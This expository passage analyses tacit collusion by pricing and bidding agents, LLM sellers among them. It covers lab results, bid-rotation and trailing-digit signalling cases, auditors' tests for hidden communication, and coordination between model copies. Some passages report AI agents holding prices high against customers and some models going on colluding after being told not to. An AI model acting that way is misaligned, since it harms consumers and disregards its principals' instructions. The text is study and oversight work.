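The first two rows fit the theory well. For the third, the simplified model with two prices predicts competition, because collusion in that model requires both sellers to be patient. But a patient seller can profit from keeping its price high alone. If it stays at 1.65 while the other posts its best reply of about 1.55, it earns 23.7 a round, compared with 22.3 under competition. A patient seller that expects its own price cut to bring prices down for good therefore has a reason to keep its price high even when the other undercuts it.

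The pair with unequal information behaved much as the formula with ρ suggests. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the agent that could not see its rival's prices stayed at 1.60. The other tested higher prices, found that its rival did not follow, and settled at the lower price of 1.55. It risked little retaliation because its rival could not see the cut, although the rival could have suspected one from its own falling sales.

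The Q-learners had trained against each other until their best price in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. Against a language model, they kept jumping between prices. The language model tried to hold its price steady, then cut it. Keppo and colleagues conclude that mixing the two kinds of algorithm disrupts collusion entirely. This is true of stable collusion, but the Q-learner that kept learning and its rival ended up with prices as high as those of the pair with unequal information.

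Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators might encourage firms to use different algorithms. Lee's results make this look unreliable, because profits seem to depend on which models are in the market, not on how many different ones there are. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers together captured 92 percent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, more than four Gemini sellers or four Claude sellers did. A market with one seller from each of the four providers captured only 2 percent.

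How a firm sets up its agent can matter as much as the choice of model. Bichler and colleagues found that agents kept prices high when they saw the full list of past prices and chose a new price every round. Other agents saw only a summary and, every 25 rounds, chose a set of probabilities from which to draw their prices. These agents moved towards competition when they faced each other.

Instructions have less predictable effects. Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, and the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685. This is consistent with the results of Keppo and colleagues, whose impatient agents had a discount factor (δ) of zero and so ignored future profits. An agent with a δ of 0.9 also prefers earlier profits but is patient enough to collude.

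Telling agents not to collude has had mixed results. When Keppo and colleagues gave this instruction to two patient GPT-5-mini agents, the agents cut their prices from 2.31 to 1.04, almost down to cost. But *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that agents based on DeepSeek-R1 still tended to collude after being told not to. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that warnings were often not enough to stop seller agents from drifting to high prices. A firm therefore can't assume that instructing its agents not to collude will prevent collusion.

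The GPT-5-mini agents' price of 2.31 also shows why price alone is a poor measure of collusion. It is far above the monopoly price of 1.92, so customers lose heavily, but at that price each seller would earn about 23.9 a round, barely more than under competition. This looks more like a shared mistake than successful collusion.

### Petrol stations and laboratory markets

Evidence from real markets is scarcer. The most relevant study, by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), covers German petrol stations. As Lee summarises it, profit margins rose in places with two competing stations after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

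This pattern counts against the simplest innocent explanation, that the software is better at finding profitable prices. If it were, a station that adopted it alone should have gained too. The pattern fits an explanation in which each program had to learn how the other would respond. It does not show what the programs learned, because two programs that had both explored too little might produce the same margins as two that had learned to punish undercutting. The ATL formula again cannot distinguish these cases, since any two stations could have kept their prices high before they bought the software.

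Other field studies suggest that matching software is not always necessary. Lee cites work by Brown and MacKay showing that all sellers' prices can rise when only some adopt faster pricing technology.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* discusses the objection that laboratory markets make collusion too easy. Sceptics argue that real sellers face uncertain demand, different costs, regulators and new competitors, and that agents playing the same small game hundreds of times may simply be exploiting its structure. The paper responds that real markets also have features that help sellers coordinate, such as regular seasons and a stable set of competitors. It adds that nobody can measure collusive profits directly in a real market, because nobody knows the true demand.

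Experiments have tested some of the sceptics' objections, with mixed results. Fish and colleagues found that prices stayed above the competitive level when demand varied at random, when one seller had a better product, and when the two agents had different instructions. Keppo and colleagues found that larger differences between sellers reduced prices considerably. Together, the experiments are strong evidence that AI sellers can reach high prices without communicating, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the result changes with the model, the instructions and the number of sellers.

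The reason the agents kept their prices high matters for this dispute. If they did so to avoid punishment by rivals, no firm could profit by cutting its price, and high prices should survive in real markets. If they were merely slow to react, a firm that noticed this could profit by undercutting them. Something like that happened when Lee put two DeepSeek sellers in a market with two Gemini sellers. DeepSeek charged 1.79 on average, six cents less than Gemini, and earned more, while Gemini rarely responded. But DeepSeek stayed just below Gemini's prices, so customers still paid far more than the competitive price of 1.33.

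## Bidders with private costs

Every pricing market passes the common-knowledge test, because sellers can hold a high price without knowing anything about one another. Bidders who divide contracts among themselves may need to know each other's costs, and in that case their market can fail the test.

Suppose a city puts a similar job out to tender every month and only two firms can do it. Each firm's cost is low (L) or high (H) with equal chance, independently of the other's, and each firm sees only its own. They decide simultaneously whether to submit a sealed bid. Bids are expensive to prepare, and a firm that bids alone can charge the most the city will pay. As a bidding ring, the two firms therefore want exactly one bid, from a firm whose cost is no higher than the other's.

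| State | Bidder 1's cost | Bidder 2's cost | What the ring wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| LL | low | low | either bids alone |
| LH | low | high | bidder 1 bids alone |
| HL | high | low | bidder 2 bids alone |
| HH | high | high | either bids alone |

Bidder 1 cannot tell LL from LH, or HL from HH. Bidder 2 cannot tell LL from HL, or LH from HH. These confusions link all four states, so the ring passes the test only if one uniform pair of strategies succeeds in every state.

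No pair of strategies succeeds in all three of the states LH, HL and LL. A pair succeeds in LH only if bidder 1 bids when its cost is low, and in HL only if bidder 2 bids when its cost is low. But then both bid in LL, and the pair fails there. The formula is therefore false under the common-knowledge reading, whatever the actual costs are.

### A ceiling of three in four

Since the four states are equally likely, no pair of strategies can succeed more than 75 percent of the time. Some plans reach that figure:

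| Plan | LL | LH | HL | HH | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 always bids, bidder 2 never does | yes | yes | no | yes | 3/4 |
| Bidder 2 always bids, bidder 1 never does | yes | no | yes | yes | 3/4 |
| Each bids when its own cost is low | no | yes | yes | no | 1/2 |
| Each tosses a fair coin | half the time | a quarter of the time | a quarter of the time | half the time | 3/8 |

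Only the top two plans reach the ceiling, and neither uses the costs. A plan that succeeds in both LH and HL must have each firm bid exactly when its cost is low, so it fails in both LL and HH.

Shared randomness doesn't raise the best success rate above 3/4. Suppose both bidders see the same random number r before each tender and use it to choose a pair of strategies. If the pair chosen for r succeeds in w(r) of the four states, the overall success rate is the average of w(r)/4. Since w(r) is at most 3, this average is at most 3/4. The same argument covers private coin tosses. It requires only that the random numbers are independent of the costs.

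The limit disappears if the bidders pool their information. *Knowledge Sharing in Coalitions* (Jiang, Zhang and Perrussel, 2015) gives ATL a semantics based on distributed knowledge, so each coalition member's strategy may depend on anything the group knows between them. Its example is a shell game in which one guesser sees where the ball goes but cannot choose a shell, while the other chooses without having seen. Neither can be sure of winning alone, but together they can. Similarly, if the bidders know both costs, the rule "the cheaper firm bids, and bidder 1 bids if the costs are equal" succeeds in all four states.

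The bidders can also succeed in all four states without sharing everything. Bidder 1 tells bidder 2, in a single yes-or-no message, whether its cost is low. If it is, bidder 1 bids and bidder 2 stays out. If not, bidder 2 bids and bidder 1 stays out.

Such a message has to be honest, though, and a firm with high costs may want the contract enough to lie. Aoyagi (2003) reports McAfee and McMillan's result that bidders who can talk before a single auction can collude fully if they can also pay one another, but that their scope for collusion is severely limited if they can't. The ATL formula leaves out the incentive to lie, as it left out the gains from undercutting.

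The ceiling also depends on the ring wanting only one bid. Suppose the city will pay at most 100 and the firms don't mind preparing two bids. If each firm bids 99 when its cost is low and 100 when it is high, the contract always goes to a firm whose cost is no higher than the other's, at a price of at least 99. These strategies are uniform, so the ring passes the test for that goal. The firms don't need to exchange messages because the auction compares their costs through the bids. An analyst who wrongly assumed that the ring wanted only one bid would miss this plan.

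### Evidence of a channel the model leaves out

If two agents exceed the ceiling over many tenders, with new costs in each, information that the model does not contain has probably passed between them. The auditor can conclude this without finding or decoding a message.

Suppose that the agents succeed in 95 of 100 tenders. For agents with a success rate of exactly 3/4, the chance of a record at least this good is

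P(X ≥ 95) = Σ (from k = 95 to 100) C(100, k) × (3/4)ᵏ × (1/4)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁷,

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k tenders succeed. That is about one in 8.5 million. Less striking records are much weaker evidence:

| Successes in 100 tenders | Chance of at least this many at the ceiling |
|---|---|
| 80 | 15 percent |
| 85 | 1.1 percent |
| 90 | 1 in 7,300 |
| 95 | 1 in 8.5 million |

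The calculation still holds if the agents learn and change their plans as they go. They can learn nothing from earlier tenders about the fresh costs in the next one, so their chance of success in each new tender is at most 3/4, whatever happened before.

An auditor who screens many pairs of agents needs a strict threshold. Among 10,000 pairs that perform at the ceiling without any channel, one or two would probably reach 90 successes by luck. The auditor should also fix the number of tenders in advance, because stopping after a good run would make luck look like communication.

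More serious errors can come from the cost data. If costs are high only one time in ten, independently for each firm, a single designated bidder does the job 91 percent of the time, because the plan fails only when that bidder is expensive and the other is cheap. Costs that move together raise the ceiling too. Suppose both firms' costs follow the oil price and match nine times in ten, with each kind of mismatch equally likely. A designated bidder then succeeds 95 percent of the time, and 95 successes in 100 would be entirely ordinary. For any distribution of costs, the ceiling is the largest of

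1 − P(HL), 1 − P(LH) and P(LH) + P(HL).

The auditor therefore needs to know the true costs, how they are related and what each firm could observe before bidding. Records of past tenders rarely include all this. Testing the agents in a simulated market is easier, because the auditor can draw the costs at random and make both agents decide before either sees the other's decision.

Even then, a record far above the ceiling shows only that information passed, not that the agents intended to pass it. The agents may have exchanged coded messages, the simulation may have started the second agent after the first and let it see the first agent's bid, or a shared data supplier may have leaked one firm's costs to the other. To find the channel, the auditor would have to block possible channels one at a time and see when the success rate falls.

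A success rate below the ceiling doesn't rule out collusion. The agents may have a communication channel and use it sparingly, or they may succeed often enough without one. If a leak raises their success rate to only 80 percent, an auditor who accepts a 1 percent risk of a false alarm needs roughly 900 tenders to have a 90 percent chance of detecting it.

### Turns, calendars and the phases of the moon

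Costs matter only because the ring wants the cheaper firm to do the work. If it wants exactly one bid, from either firm, it passes the common-knowledge test. Bidder 1 can bid in odd months and bidder 2 in even months. Both know the date, so the strategies are uniform, and exactly one firm bids whatever their costs.

The ring still has a selection problem, because giving bidder 2 the odd months would work equally well. Once the firms have settled on a schedule, they need no further contact. The right firm bids in three tenders out of four, so an auditor looking for records above the ceiling would not notice the rotation. The auditor would detect it much sooner by counting how often exactly one firm bids.

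American makers of heavy electrical equipment used a calendar of this sort in the 1950s. According to TIME's *The Great Conspiracy*, a report on the sentencing of 29 companies and 44 executives, a "phase of the moon" system set when each firm would bid high or low. The Ohio Attorney General's *The Legal Side of the Moon* (2017) adds that the losing firms submitted slightly higher bids, which made the bidding look competitive. The rotation ran for an estimated seven years and covered bids worth over $175 million a year. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company that bought from the firms, became suspicious after receiving identical or nearly identical bids.

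The firms used the moon to coordinate on the day of a tender without a phone call, but they still communicated at other times. Five of them met 25 times between November 1958 and October 1959, according to the Ohio Attorney General. TIME describes executives gathering at conventions and in hotels, homes and resorts to set prices and divide markets. An investigator who had only the bids could have found the pattern but not the meetings. The ATL formula also cannot distinguish a rotation that executives agreed on in a hotel from one that their firms fell into by habit.

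Bidders can also divide up goods rather than dates. *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) gives an example with two buyers and two identical items. The price per item starts at zero and rises until the buyers want no more than two items between them. Each buyer values both items equally, at a private amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 100.

Suppose a buyer values each item at 60. If she asks for only one item at once, she gets it free and gains 60. To win both, she has to let the price climb until her rival gives up on his last item. If his value is x, she gains 2 × (60 − x) when x is below 60 and nothing otherwise, which averages 36. A buyer with value v gains v by asking for one item and an average of v²/100 by bidding for two, so asking for one is at least as good for every buyer. Under Cramton and Schwartz's assumptions about how buyers reason,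 both immediately reduce their demand to one item and the seller earns nothing. Neither learns the other's value, so one item may go to a buyer who values it less than the other buyer would have valued a second item.

A division that ignores costs can even be the most profitable one for a cartel. Athey and Bagwell studied sellers whose private costs never change. If the sellers are patient enough and the distribution of costs meets a technical condition, they profit most by charging one price and splitting the market equally, whatever their costs. When costs change over time, sellers earn more by shifting some of the sales to whoever has lower costs at the time.

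### Bids that carry messages

In the sealed tender, neither firm sees the other's decision in time to use it. Suppose instead that bidder 2 can see whether bidder 1 has bid before choosing whether to bid itself. Bidder 1 bids if its cost is low, and bidder 2 bids if bidder 1 has not. This succeeds in all four states because bidder 1's decision gives bidder 2 the same information as the yes-or-no message. The ring therefore passes the common-knowledge test without an added channel for messages.

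Under perfect recall, a bidder can also use signals from much earlier. Suppose the firms bid on a small job and then, with the same costs, on a large one. On the small job, each firm ends its bid with the digit 1 if its cost is low and 2 if it is high. Both firms see and remember these digits, so they know which of them should take the large job. At the start, this plan works from every state in the neighbourhood, so it counts as an ability in the logic.

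As with the robots' coin, the analyst has to run the test at the start, because the formula for the large job becomes false once the digits are public. The neighbourhood then includes histories in which a firm with high costs ended its bid in 1.

Bidders used trailing digits in a real auction between August 1996 and January 1997, when the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sold 1,479 radio licences in 493 numbered markets. Bidding went in rounds and stayed open on every licence until a round passed without a new bid. After each round, the FCC published all the bids and the bidders' names. Bids were in whole dollars and often ran into the millions, so bidders could put a market number in the last three digits at almost no cost.

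Cramton and Schwartz describe a contest between two phone companies, USWest and McLeod, for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. In round 59, USWest bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had held the high bid of $287,000 since round 24. McLeod had to pay $345,000 to take Waterloo back. McLeod bid for Rochester again in round 62, and in round 64 USWest bid $62,378 on another of McLeod's licences, in Marshalltown. McLeod then gave up Rochester, which USWest won for $1,059,000.

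From these digits, McLeod could learn what USWest wanted and what it would do to get it, but not what its costs were. The digits therefore helped with the selection problem. With hundreds of markets to divide, the bidders had a vast number of ways to avoid bidding against each other and needed to settle on one.

To measure the practice, Cramton and Schwartz searched all 23,157 bids for cases where a bidder attacked a rival's licence shortly after losing ground to that rival elsewhere. A program picked out 559 candidates, which they checked, partly by judgement, to identify 37 bouts of retaliation. Six of the 153 registered bidders signalled regularly, and they won about 40 percent of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. On the two blocks of licences open to bidders of any size, these six paid $2.50 per person covered, compared with $4.34 for everyone else.

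Prices were not noticeably lower on the licences that bidders won by signalling, perhaps because bidders retaliated mainly where competition was strong. Cramton and Schwartz also warn that their evidence is circumstantial and make no claims about what the bidders intended.

The codes may not have been essential. The signalling bidder got its licence within five rounds in 12 of the 23 bouts with coded digits and in 7 of the 14 without. In later auctions, the FCC limited bidders to nine set increments, which made coding harder, but a bidder could still retaliate by bidding on a licence that its rival wanted. Sherstyuk found in *Collusion in private value ascending price auctions* that laboratory bidders who had private values and were not allowed to communicate still colluded when they had enough to gain.

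Cramton and Schwartz call this behaviour tacit collusion, but the US government treated it as explicit. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1998) describes how one bidder, Mercury, ended a bid for Lubbock, Texas, with 013, the market number for Amarillo. Its rival High Plains held the high bid in Amarillo and kept bidding for Lubbock. Mercury then bid for Amarillo with the ending 264, the market number for Lubbock. High Plains stopped bidding for Lubbock in round 128, and Mercury stopped bidding for Amarillo. In *Justice Department Sues Three Firms Over FCC Auction Practices* (1998), the head of the department's antitrust division called such invitations "as clear and unmistakable" as those made in person or by phone. Mercury settled without a trial or an admission, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (1999).

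If tacit collusion means coordination without messages, a pass on the test is ambiguous when agents can see each other's bids, because the bids themselves can act as messages. An analyst can reduce this ambiguity by running the test again on a model that hides each bid until the sale ends. A bidding ring that passes only when bids are visible relies on information from those bids.

### When rivals' actions are hidden

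Unlike the spectrum bidders, who saw every bid, many sellers see only the effects of their rivals' actions. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, asked how a cartel could police itself when demand is uncertain. Each firm in their model observes the market price but not the others' output. If the price drops, a rival may have secretly produced more, or customers may have bought less.

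The cartel responds by starting a price war whenever the price falls too low and ending it after a while. If every firm follows this plan, each price war is triggered by weak demand rather than cheating, and the firms can work this out. They still have to fight it, because cheating would be profitable if low prices went unpunished. An investigator who sees prices collapse therefore can't conclude that the firms were competing all along.

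All the firms in that model see the same price, so the start of a price war is common knowledge. Coordination is harder under private monitoring, where each firm has its own evidence, such as its own sales. A firm with poor sales may suspect a rival of cheating while the rival has no idea anything is wrong.

Game theorists avoid this problem with what they call a belief-free equilibrium. Each player chooses at random between certain actions, with probabilities that depend on what it has seen. Whatever the player's private history, these probabilities make the other player equally well off with any of its own recommended actions, so neither has to guess what the other saw. Players can cooperate this way, with some lapses, even when the history is far from common knowledge. This is further evidence against the claim that tacit coordination requires common knowledge.

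Sugaya (2011) proved that in almost all repeated games with private monitoring where each player can receive enough different signals, sufficiently patient players can sustain practically any outcome that gives each of them a higher payoff than the others could hold it down to. They can do this without communicating or sharing a random device.

Communication can still matter when patience is limited. Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, set an upper limit on what players can earn without communicating. The limit is defined using a hypothetical adviser who draws a joint plan at random for a single round. Players must decide whether to obey before they hear their own part. This adviser could arrange the average payoffs of any equilibrium of the repeated game without communication, with no player able to gain more than a small amount ε by refusing.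 The size of ε depends on the players' patience and on how well they can monitor one another.

Awaya and Krishna then give conditions under which players who can exchange free, unverifiable messages earn nearly the most possible, which is more than this limit allows. Sellers might, for instance, compare sales figures to detect a secret price cut, which tends to raise one firm's sales and lower another's. Their limit resembles the three-in-four ceiling, because profits above it would be evidence of communication. It is harder to use, though, because an auditor would have to know the firms' patience and the quality of their information, and assume that they were playing an equilibrium.

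### Generators on a power grid

Electricity markets combine private costs with hidden bids. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) simulates a grid with seven locations and four generators, each run by a learning agent. In every round, the agents submit bids and the market operator chooses the cheapest way to meet demand, which also sets a price at each location. Each agent then sees how much it sold, its own profit and all seven prices, but never its rivals' bids or profits.

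The researchers built 18 versions of this market, varying demand, the spread of the generators' costs and whether the power lines had limited capacity. They trained the agents for 100,000 rounds in each. Demand and costs stayed fixed within a version, so the ceiling for fresh costs does not apply. The common-knowledge test would not help either, because the generators can always bid high and so pass it automatically, like sellers who set their own prices.

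With ample power lines, prices were generally only modestly above the competitive level. With limited lines they were much higher, especially when demand was high. But a generator behind a congested line can charge more without any help from its rivals, so high prices alone were poor evidence of collusion. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou chose three of the markets with limited lines for closer study and ran three checks on each:

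- **Punishment:** they forced one generator to bid for its own immediate profit and watched how the others responded.
- **Short sight:** they retrained the agents with very little memory and almost no concern for future profits.
- **Competitive replies:** they let each generator in turn switch to its most profitable immediate bid, again and again, to see whether early gains turned into losses.

Of the three markets, the two with low demand gave results consistent with collusion. When one generator deviated, its rivals hurt it by lowering their bids, and later raised them again. In one of these markets, one of the three rivals barely reacted, possibly because the other two could punish the deviator without it. Competitive replies raised profits at first but generally left the generators worse off than before. The medium-demand market had high prices but showed none of these patterns, so Seredyński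 and Tsaousoglou attribute its prices to congestion.

As a theory of collusion predicts, the short-sighted agents no longer punished anyone, but their bids were not consistently lower. Part of the high price in the two suspicious markets must therefore come from the grid itself. And since the researchers deliberately picked markets that looked informative, two suspicious markets out of three are weak evidence of how often collusion would arise.

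The agents did not communicate when they bid. During training, however, the software that scored each agent's bids could use information from the whole market, including facts the agent would never see when bidding.

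## Learned policies: agents trained together, trained apart, or copied

The agents on the simulated power grid learned to bid together, while software with access to data on the whole market scored their bids. Before deployment, this kind of training gives each agent a learned policy, which is a rule from observations to actions. Policies trained together already form a joint strategy, so no agent has to find that strategy or know that it wins. The common-knowledge test concerns what the agents could work out for themselves, which may be irrelevant for agents trained this way.

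### Training as a consulting firm

When a consulting firm plans for a company's staff, as in the example from Jamroga and Ågotnes, only the consultants need to know that the plan is a good one. Joint training can take the consultants' place. To model this, we add an extra agent t to the game structure to represent the training process. It takes no actions, but there may be states it cannot tell apart. In Constructive Strategic Logic, the matching formula is

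𝕂ₜ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ,

which is true in a state q when one uniform joint strategy for A achieves φ from every state that t cannot tell apart from q. Each member's strategy must still be uniform, because each member acts only on what it sees. But the number of states that the strategy has to cover now depends on t's uncertainty, not on the members'.

In the example of the two people in London in winter, agent 1 was sure of plan P, agent 2 was sure of plan Q, and they missed each other. Suppose instead that they are programs, and the developers know that the pair will only ever run in London in winter. Then 𝕂ₜ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ X success is true, because P works there, and the developers can install P in both. The programs will meet, even though they fail the common-knowledge test. Agent 2 does not even know that P works, since it cannot rule out summer.

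Such precise information is rarely available during training. Training ends before deployment, so t usually cannot distinguish any of the agents' possible starting situations. If the pair might start in any of the three states, the formula is false, because no plan works in all three. The bidding ring's ceiling of three in four also applies to bidders who trained together, because the costs in next month's tender are unknown during training.

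Joint training does solve the selection problem. The two generals failed because each had to guess which hour the other would choose. A single training process sets both policies, so it can make both generals choose five o'clock.

Training keeps policies that scored well in simulation, but it seldom proves that they will win. A developer can usually claim only that the policies succeed with some probability d in the situations used in training. The card-playing robots could learn their plan this way from random deals and win five games in six without common knowledge.

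### Common knowledge as a design tool

*Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that builds common knowledge into the training of teams whose members cannot talk once they are deployed. Each agent sees everything within its field of view, and all the agents know how far the others can see. A group therefore has common knowledge of whatever all its members see, but only if they can all see one another.

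Every member of a group can then feed the same shared facts into the same joint policy, work out the same joint action and carry out its own part. If the policy is random, the agents also share a random seed, a starting number that makes their random draws match. When the shared facts aren't informative enough, the policy can divide the group into smaller groups that share more facts, or let each agent act on its own observations.

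The researchers tested this on a game in which two agents each choose one of five actions. The payoffs come from one of two tables, chosen at random. In the first, the agents earn the top payoff of 1 if both choose action 1 or both choose action 5. In the second, they earn it if one chooses action 1 and the other action 5. Both tables also contain a compromise worth 0.8. Sometimes both agents can see which table applies, and this is common knowledge. At other times, each sees it with probability one half and does not know whether the other does.

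Agents have a selection problem here even when the table is common knowledge, because each table has two best pairs of actions and the agents earn nothing if they choose from different pairs. Training solved this problem, and the agents learned to act jointly when the table was common knowledge and separately when it was not. When both kinds of round occurred, they outperformed agents that always acted separately and agents that used only their common knowledge.

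The method also worked in battles from the computer game StarCraft II. When each side had three identical soldiers, agents trained with it won more than 90 percent of the time, about as often as agents trained to act separately by a standard method. In battles with two types of soldier, they learned faster than those agents and finished with a higher score.

The agents get their common knowledge of what they see from their surroundings, but the developers supply the policy and the seed. Foerster and colleagues treat the policy and the seed as common knowledge because every agent receives them. The second condition of the repaired test requires a rule that everyone is known to follow. Training supplies that rule, so an analyst who looked only at the battlefield would miss it.

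### The same game with a different partner

If training supplies the coordination, agents from the same training run should do better together (self-play) than agents from different runs (cross-play). The standard test is Hanabi, a card game in which players see their teammates' cards but not their own and use a limited number of hints to play the cards in order. A perfect score is 25. Agents that train together can invent private meanings for hints, such as "a hint about colour means play your oldest card".

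In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of play for several training methods. They also paired the agents with unfamiliar bots, some trained on records of human games and one that follows a published set of human conventions. A team that loses all its lives scores zero.

| Training method | Same run | Separate run | Bots trained on human games | Convention-following bot |
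|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with more random choices | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |

The rules of Hanabi and what each player can see are the same in every column, so the common-knowledge test gives the same result for a pair that scores 24.53 as for a pair that scores 3.96. For any target score between those numbers, the test is wrong about one of the pairs. Training methods can close the gap between separate runs, as the second and third rows show, but agents that play well with others trained by the same method may still fail badly with partners that were not.

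Other-Play, which Hu, Lerer, Peysakhovich and Foerster introduced in 2020, was an early attempt to close this gap by discouraging conventions that depend on arbitrary labels. Suppose the two generals can attack at five, six or seven, and that a joint attack is worth 1 at five or six but only 0.9 at seven. Self-play settles on five in some runs and six in others, so generals from separate runs choose the same hour about half the time and average 0.5. Other-Play randomly swaps the names "five" and "six" for one of the partners during training. Aiming for either hour then scores only 0.5 on average, so the generals in every run learn to attack at seven and score 0.9 even when paired across runs.

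Other-Play is a training version of the rules that Goranko and colleagues studied, which ignore the names of the options. The designer has to list the interchangeable options in advance, and the method helps only partly in harder games. In one version of the card game Yokai, agents trained by plain self-play scored 7.5 with partners from the same training run and 1.6 with partners from other runs, while Other-Play agents scored 6.6 and 4.8.

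### Language models that meet strangers

A language model can read a game's rules and start playing without any training in that game. Its developers have usually not trained it with its partner either. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) used small games such as Cat & Dog to test how such models choose between conventions.

Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Both earn 10 if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal for free by switching a light on or leaving it off, or she can pay 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. She can also end the game for a payoff of 1, and Bob can decline to guess for 0.5.

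The players earn 10 every time if both use "light on means cat" or both use "light on means dog", so the pair passes the common-knowledge test for a payoff of 10. But strangers with no reason to prefer either convention would guess right half the time and average zero. Their best choice is to remove the wall, which guarantees 5.

Most pairs of models scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, matched "on" with the first option, the cat, while GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took the light as a warning of a dog. Each treated its own arbitrary convention as the obvious one. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, did better by removing the wall.

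A short instruction in both agents' prompts mostly solved the problem in this game. The instruction was to avoid any plan that relied on an arbitrary convention, and agents given it consistently removed the wall. In the terms of the repaired test, it gave both agents a selection rule. The instruction was less useful in games where agents had to form a convention as they played, because it made them too cautious to try.

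Newer models are much better at this, at least when they write programs instead of choosing each move. Chirra and colleagues asked models to write a policy as code that would do well with partners written independently in other runs, and gave each run two hours to improve its policy. Each run had a differently worded prompt and could test its program only against partners it had created itself. In Yokai, programs by GPT-6 Astra scored 7.5 with themselves and 7.3 with programs from other runs, while Other-Play scored 4.8 across runs. When paired across runs, the programs also outperformed earlier methods in all six layouts of the cooking game Overcooked V2.

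Programs written by different models also worked together. Of the mixed pairs, those combining GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best. Memorized published solutions probably don't explain this, because GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchen layouts, and the programs also did well in two layouts that the researchers had just invented.

In Hanabi, the programs were weaker players but better partners for the convention-following bot. The programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 20.55 when paired with themselves, 19.50 when paired with programs from other runs, and 14.87 when paired with this bot. No earlier method had reached 6 with the bot. With the bots trained on human games, Claude's programs scored 19.34, about the same as Off-Belief Learning. When the researchers gave the model the conventions in writing, the score with the convention-following bot rose to 20.25, close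 to the 21.05 that the bot scores with itself, so a published manual can take the place of joint training.

The instructions also mattered. When the researchers asked for programs that did well with their own copies, the more capable models produced larger gaps between self-play and cross-play. Capable models can invent a private code or avoid one, depending on what their developers ask for. A regulator would therefore have reason to look for an instruction to "work well with other sellers' agents", although the experiments concern players who share a goal, which sellers mostly don't.

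### Copies that think alike

Rival firms may also buy the same model. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tests how often copies match without communicating. The researchers asked 16 language models 12 open questions, such as "name any city in the world" or "name any colour". Each question had three versions, and each model answered each version 50 times. In the first version the model only had to answer, in the second it was rewarded for matching an unseen partner, and in the third it was rewarded for differing. They also put the questions to 301 people in the United States.

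| Instruction | Two copies of one model give the same answer | Two people give the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Just answer | 58% | 14% |
| Match your partner | 72% | 31% |
| Differ from your partner | 27% | 4% |

Most of the models' success at matching comes from similarity alone, because copies of the same model agree 58 percent of the time even when they have no reason to. An incentive to match raises agreement by 14 points on average, but not for every model. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 matched 89 percent of the time when they simply answered and 79 percent when they tried to match.

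The models did adjust their answers in some cases. When asked for any positive number, they chose 1 about 6 percent of the time, but when they had to match, they chose it 79 percent of the time. Two answers drawn at random from all the models would then both be 1 about 62 percent of the time, so different models can share a focal point. But mixing models lowered overall agreement under all three instructions. When models simply answered, agreement fell to 36 percent, still well above the rate for people.

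*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) reports a less one-sided result for questions with a fixed list of answers. It used two sets of 14 questions, one already answered by about 50 people in Amsterdam and the other by about 50 in Nottingham. When the task was to choose matching answers, the models were competitive with the Amsterdam group but clearly worse than the Nottingham group, whose questions depended more on culture. Models from the same family agreed more than models from different families.

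More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B's longer explanations often ended with it picking the first option in a list the researchers had shuffled. If rival sellers' agents see their options in the same order, this habit could lead them to choose the same option.

Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) report in *More than Independent* that copies of one model also often choose the same meeting place unprompted, and that matches are rarer when two models are mixed.

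One way to check whether copies match because they know something about each other is to change what the models are told about their partners. When Ballestero and colleagues told models that they were facing an identical copy or another person, the models' written reasoning changed but their match rates barely did. In Cat & Dog, the information made things worse. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75 percent of the time without it, but only about 5 percent of the time when Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was a copy of itself. The rest of the time, it switched the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from the light.

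Similarity therefore lets copies coordinate often without the common knowledge that the repaired test requires. Telling them the truth about their partners does not reliably improve their coordination.

### Why copies match more easily than they take turns

Similarity is a disadvantage when agents need different roles. Two identical programs that make no random choices and receive the same input always do the same thing. Two generals running such a program would attack at the same hour. Two bidders running one would either both bid or both not bid, so they would never achieve the ring's goal of exactly one bid.

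Random choices help up to a point. Suppose each copy bids with probability p, independently of the other. The chance that exactly one bids is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p) = ½ − 2(p − ½)².

This probability is at most one half, which it reaches only when p = ½. With n options instead of two, the copies choose differently with probability 1 − (p₁² + … + pₙ²), which is at most 1 − 1/n.

ATL lets a joint strategy give each member a different rule, even when the members are copies of one program. For example, it allows "bidder 1 takes the odd months and bidder 2 the even months", but identical programs cannot follow this strategy unless something tells each one which bidder it is. For copies, the analyst should allow only joint strategies of the form (s, s), in which both members apply the same rule s to whatever input they receive. The table compares the results for the two tasks.

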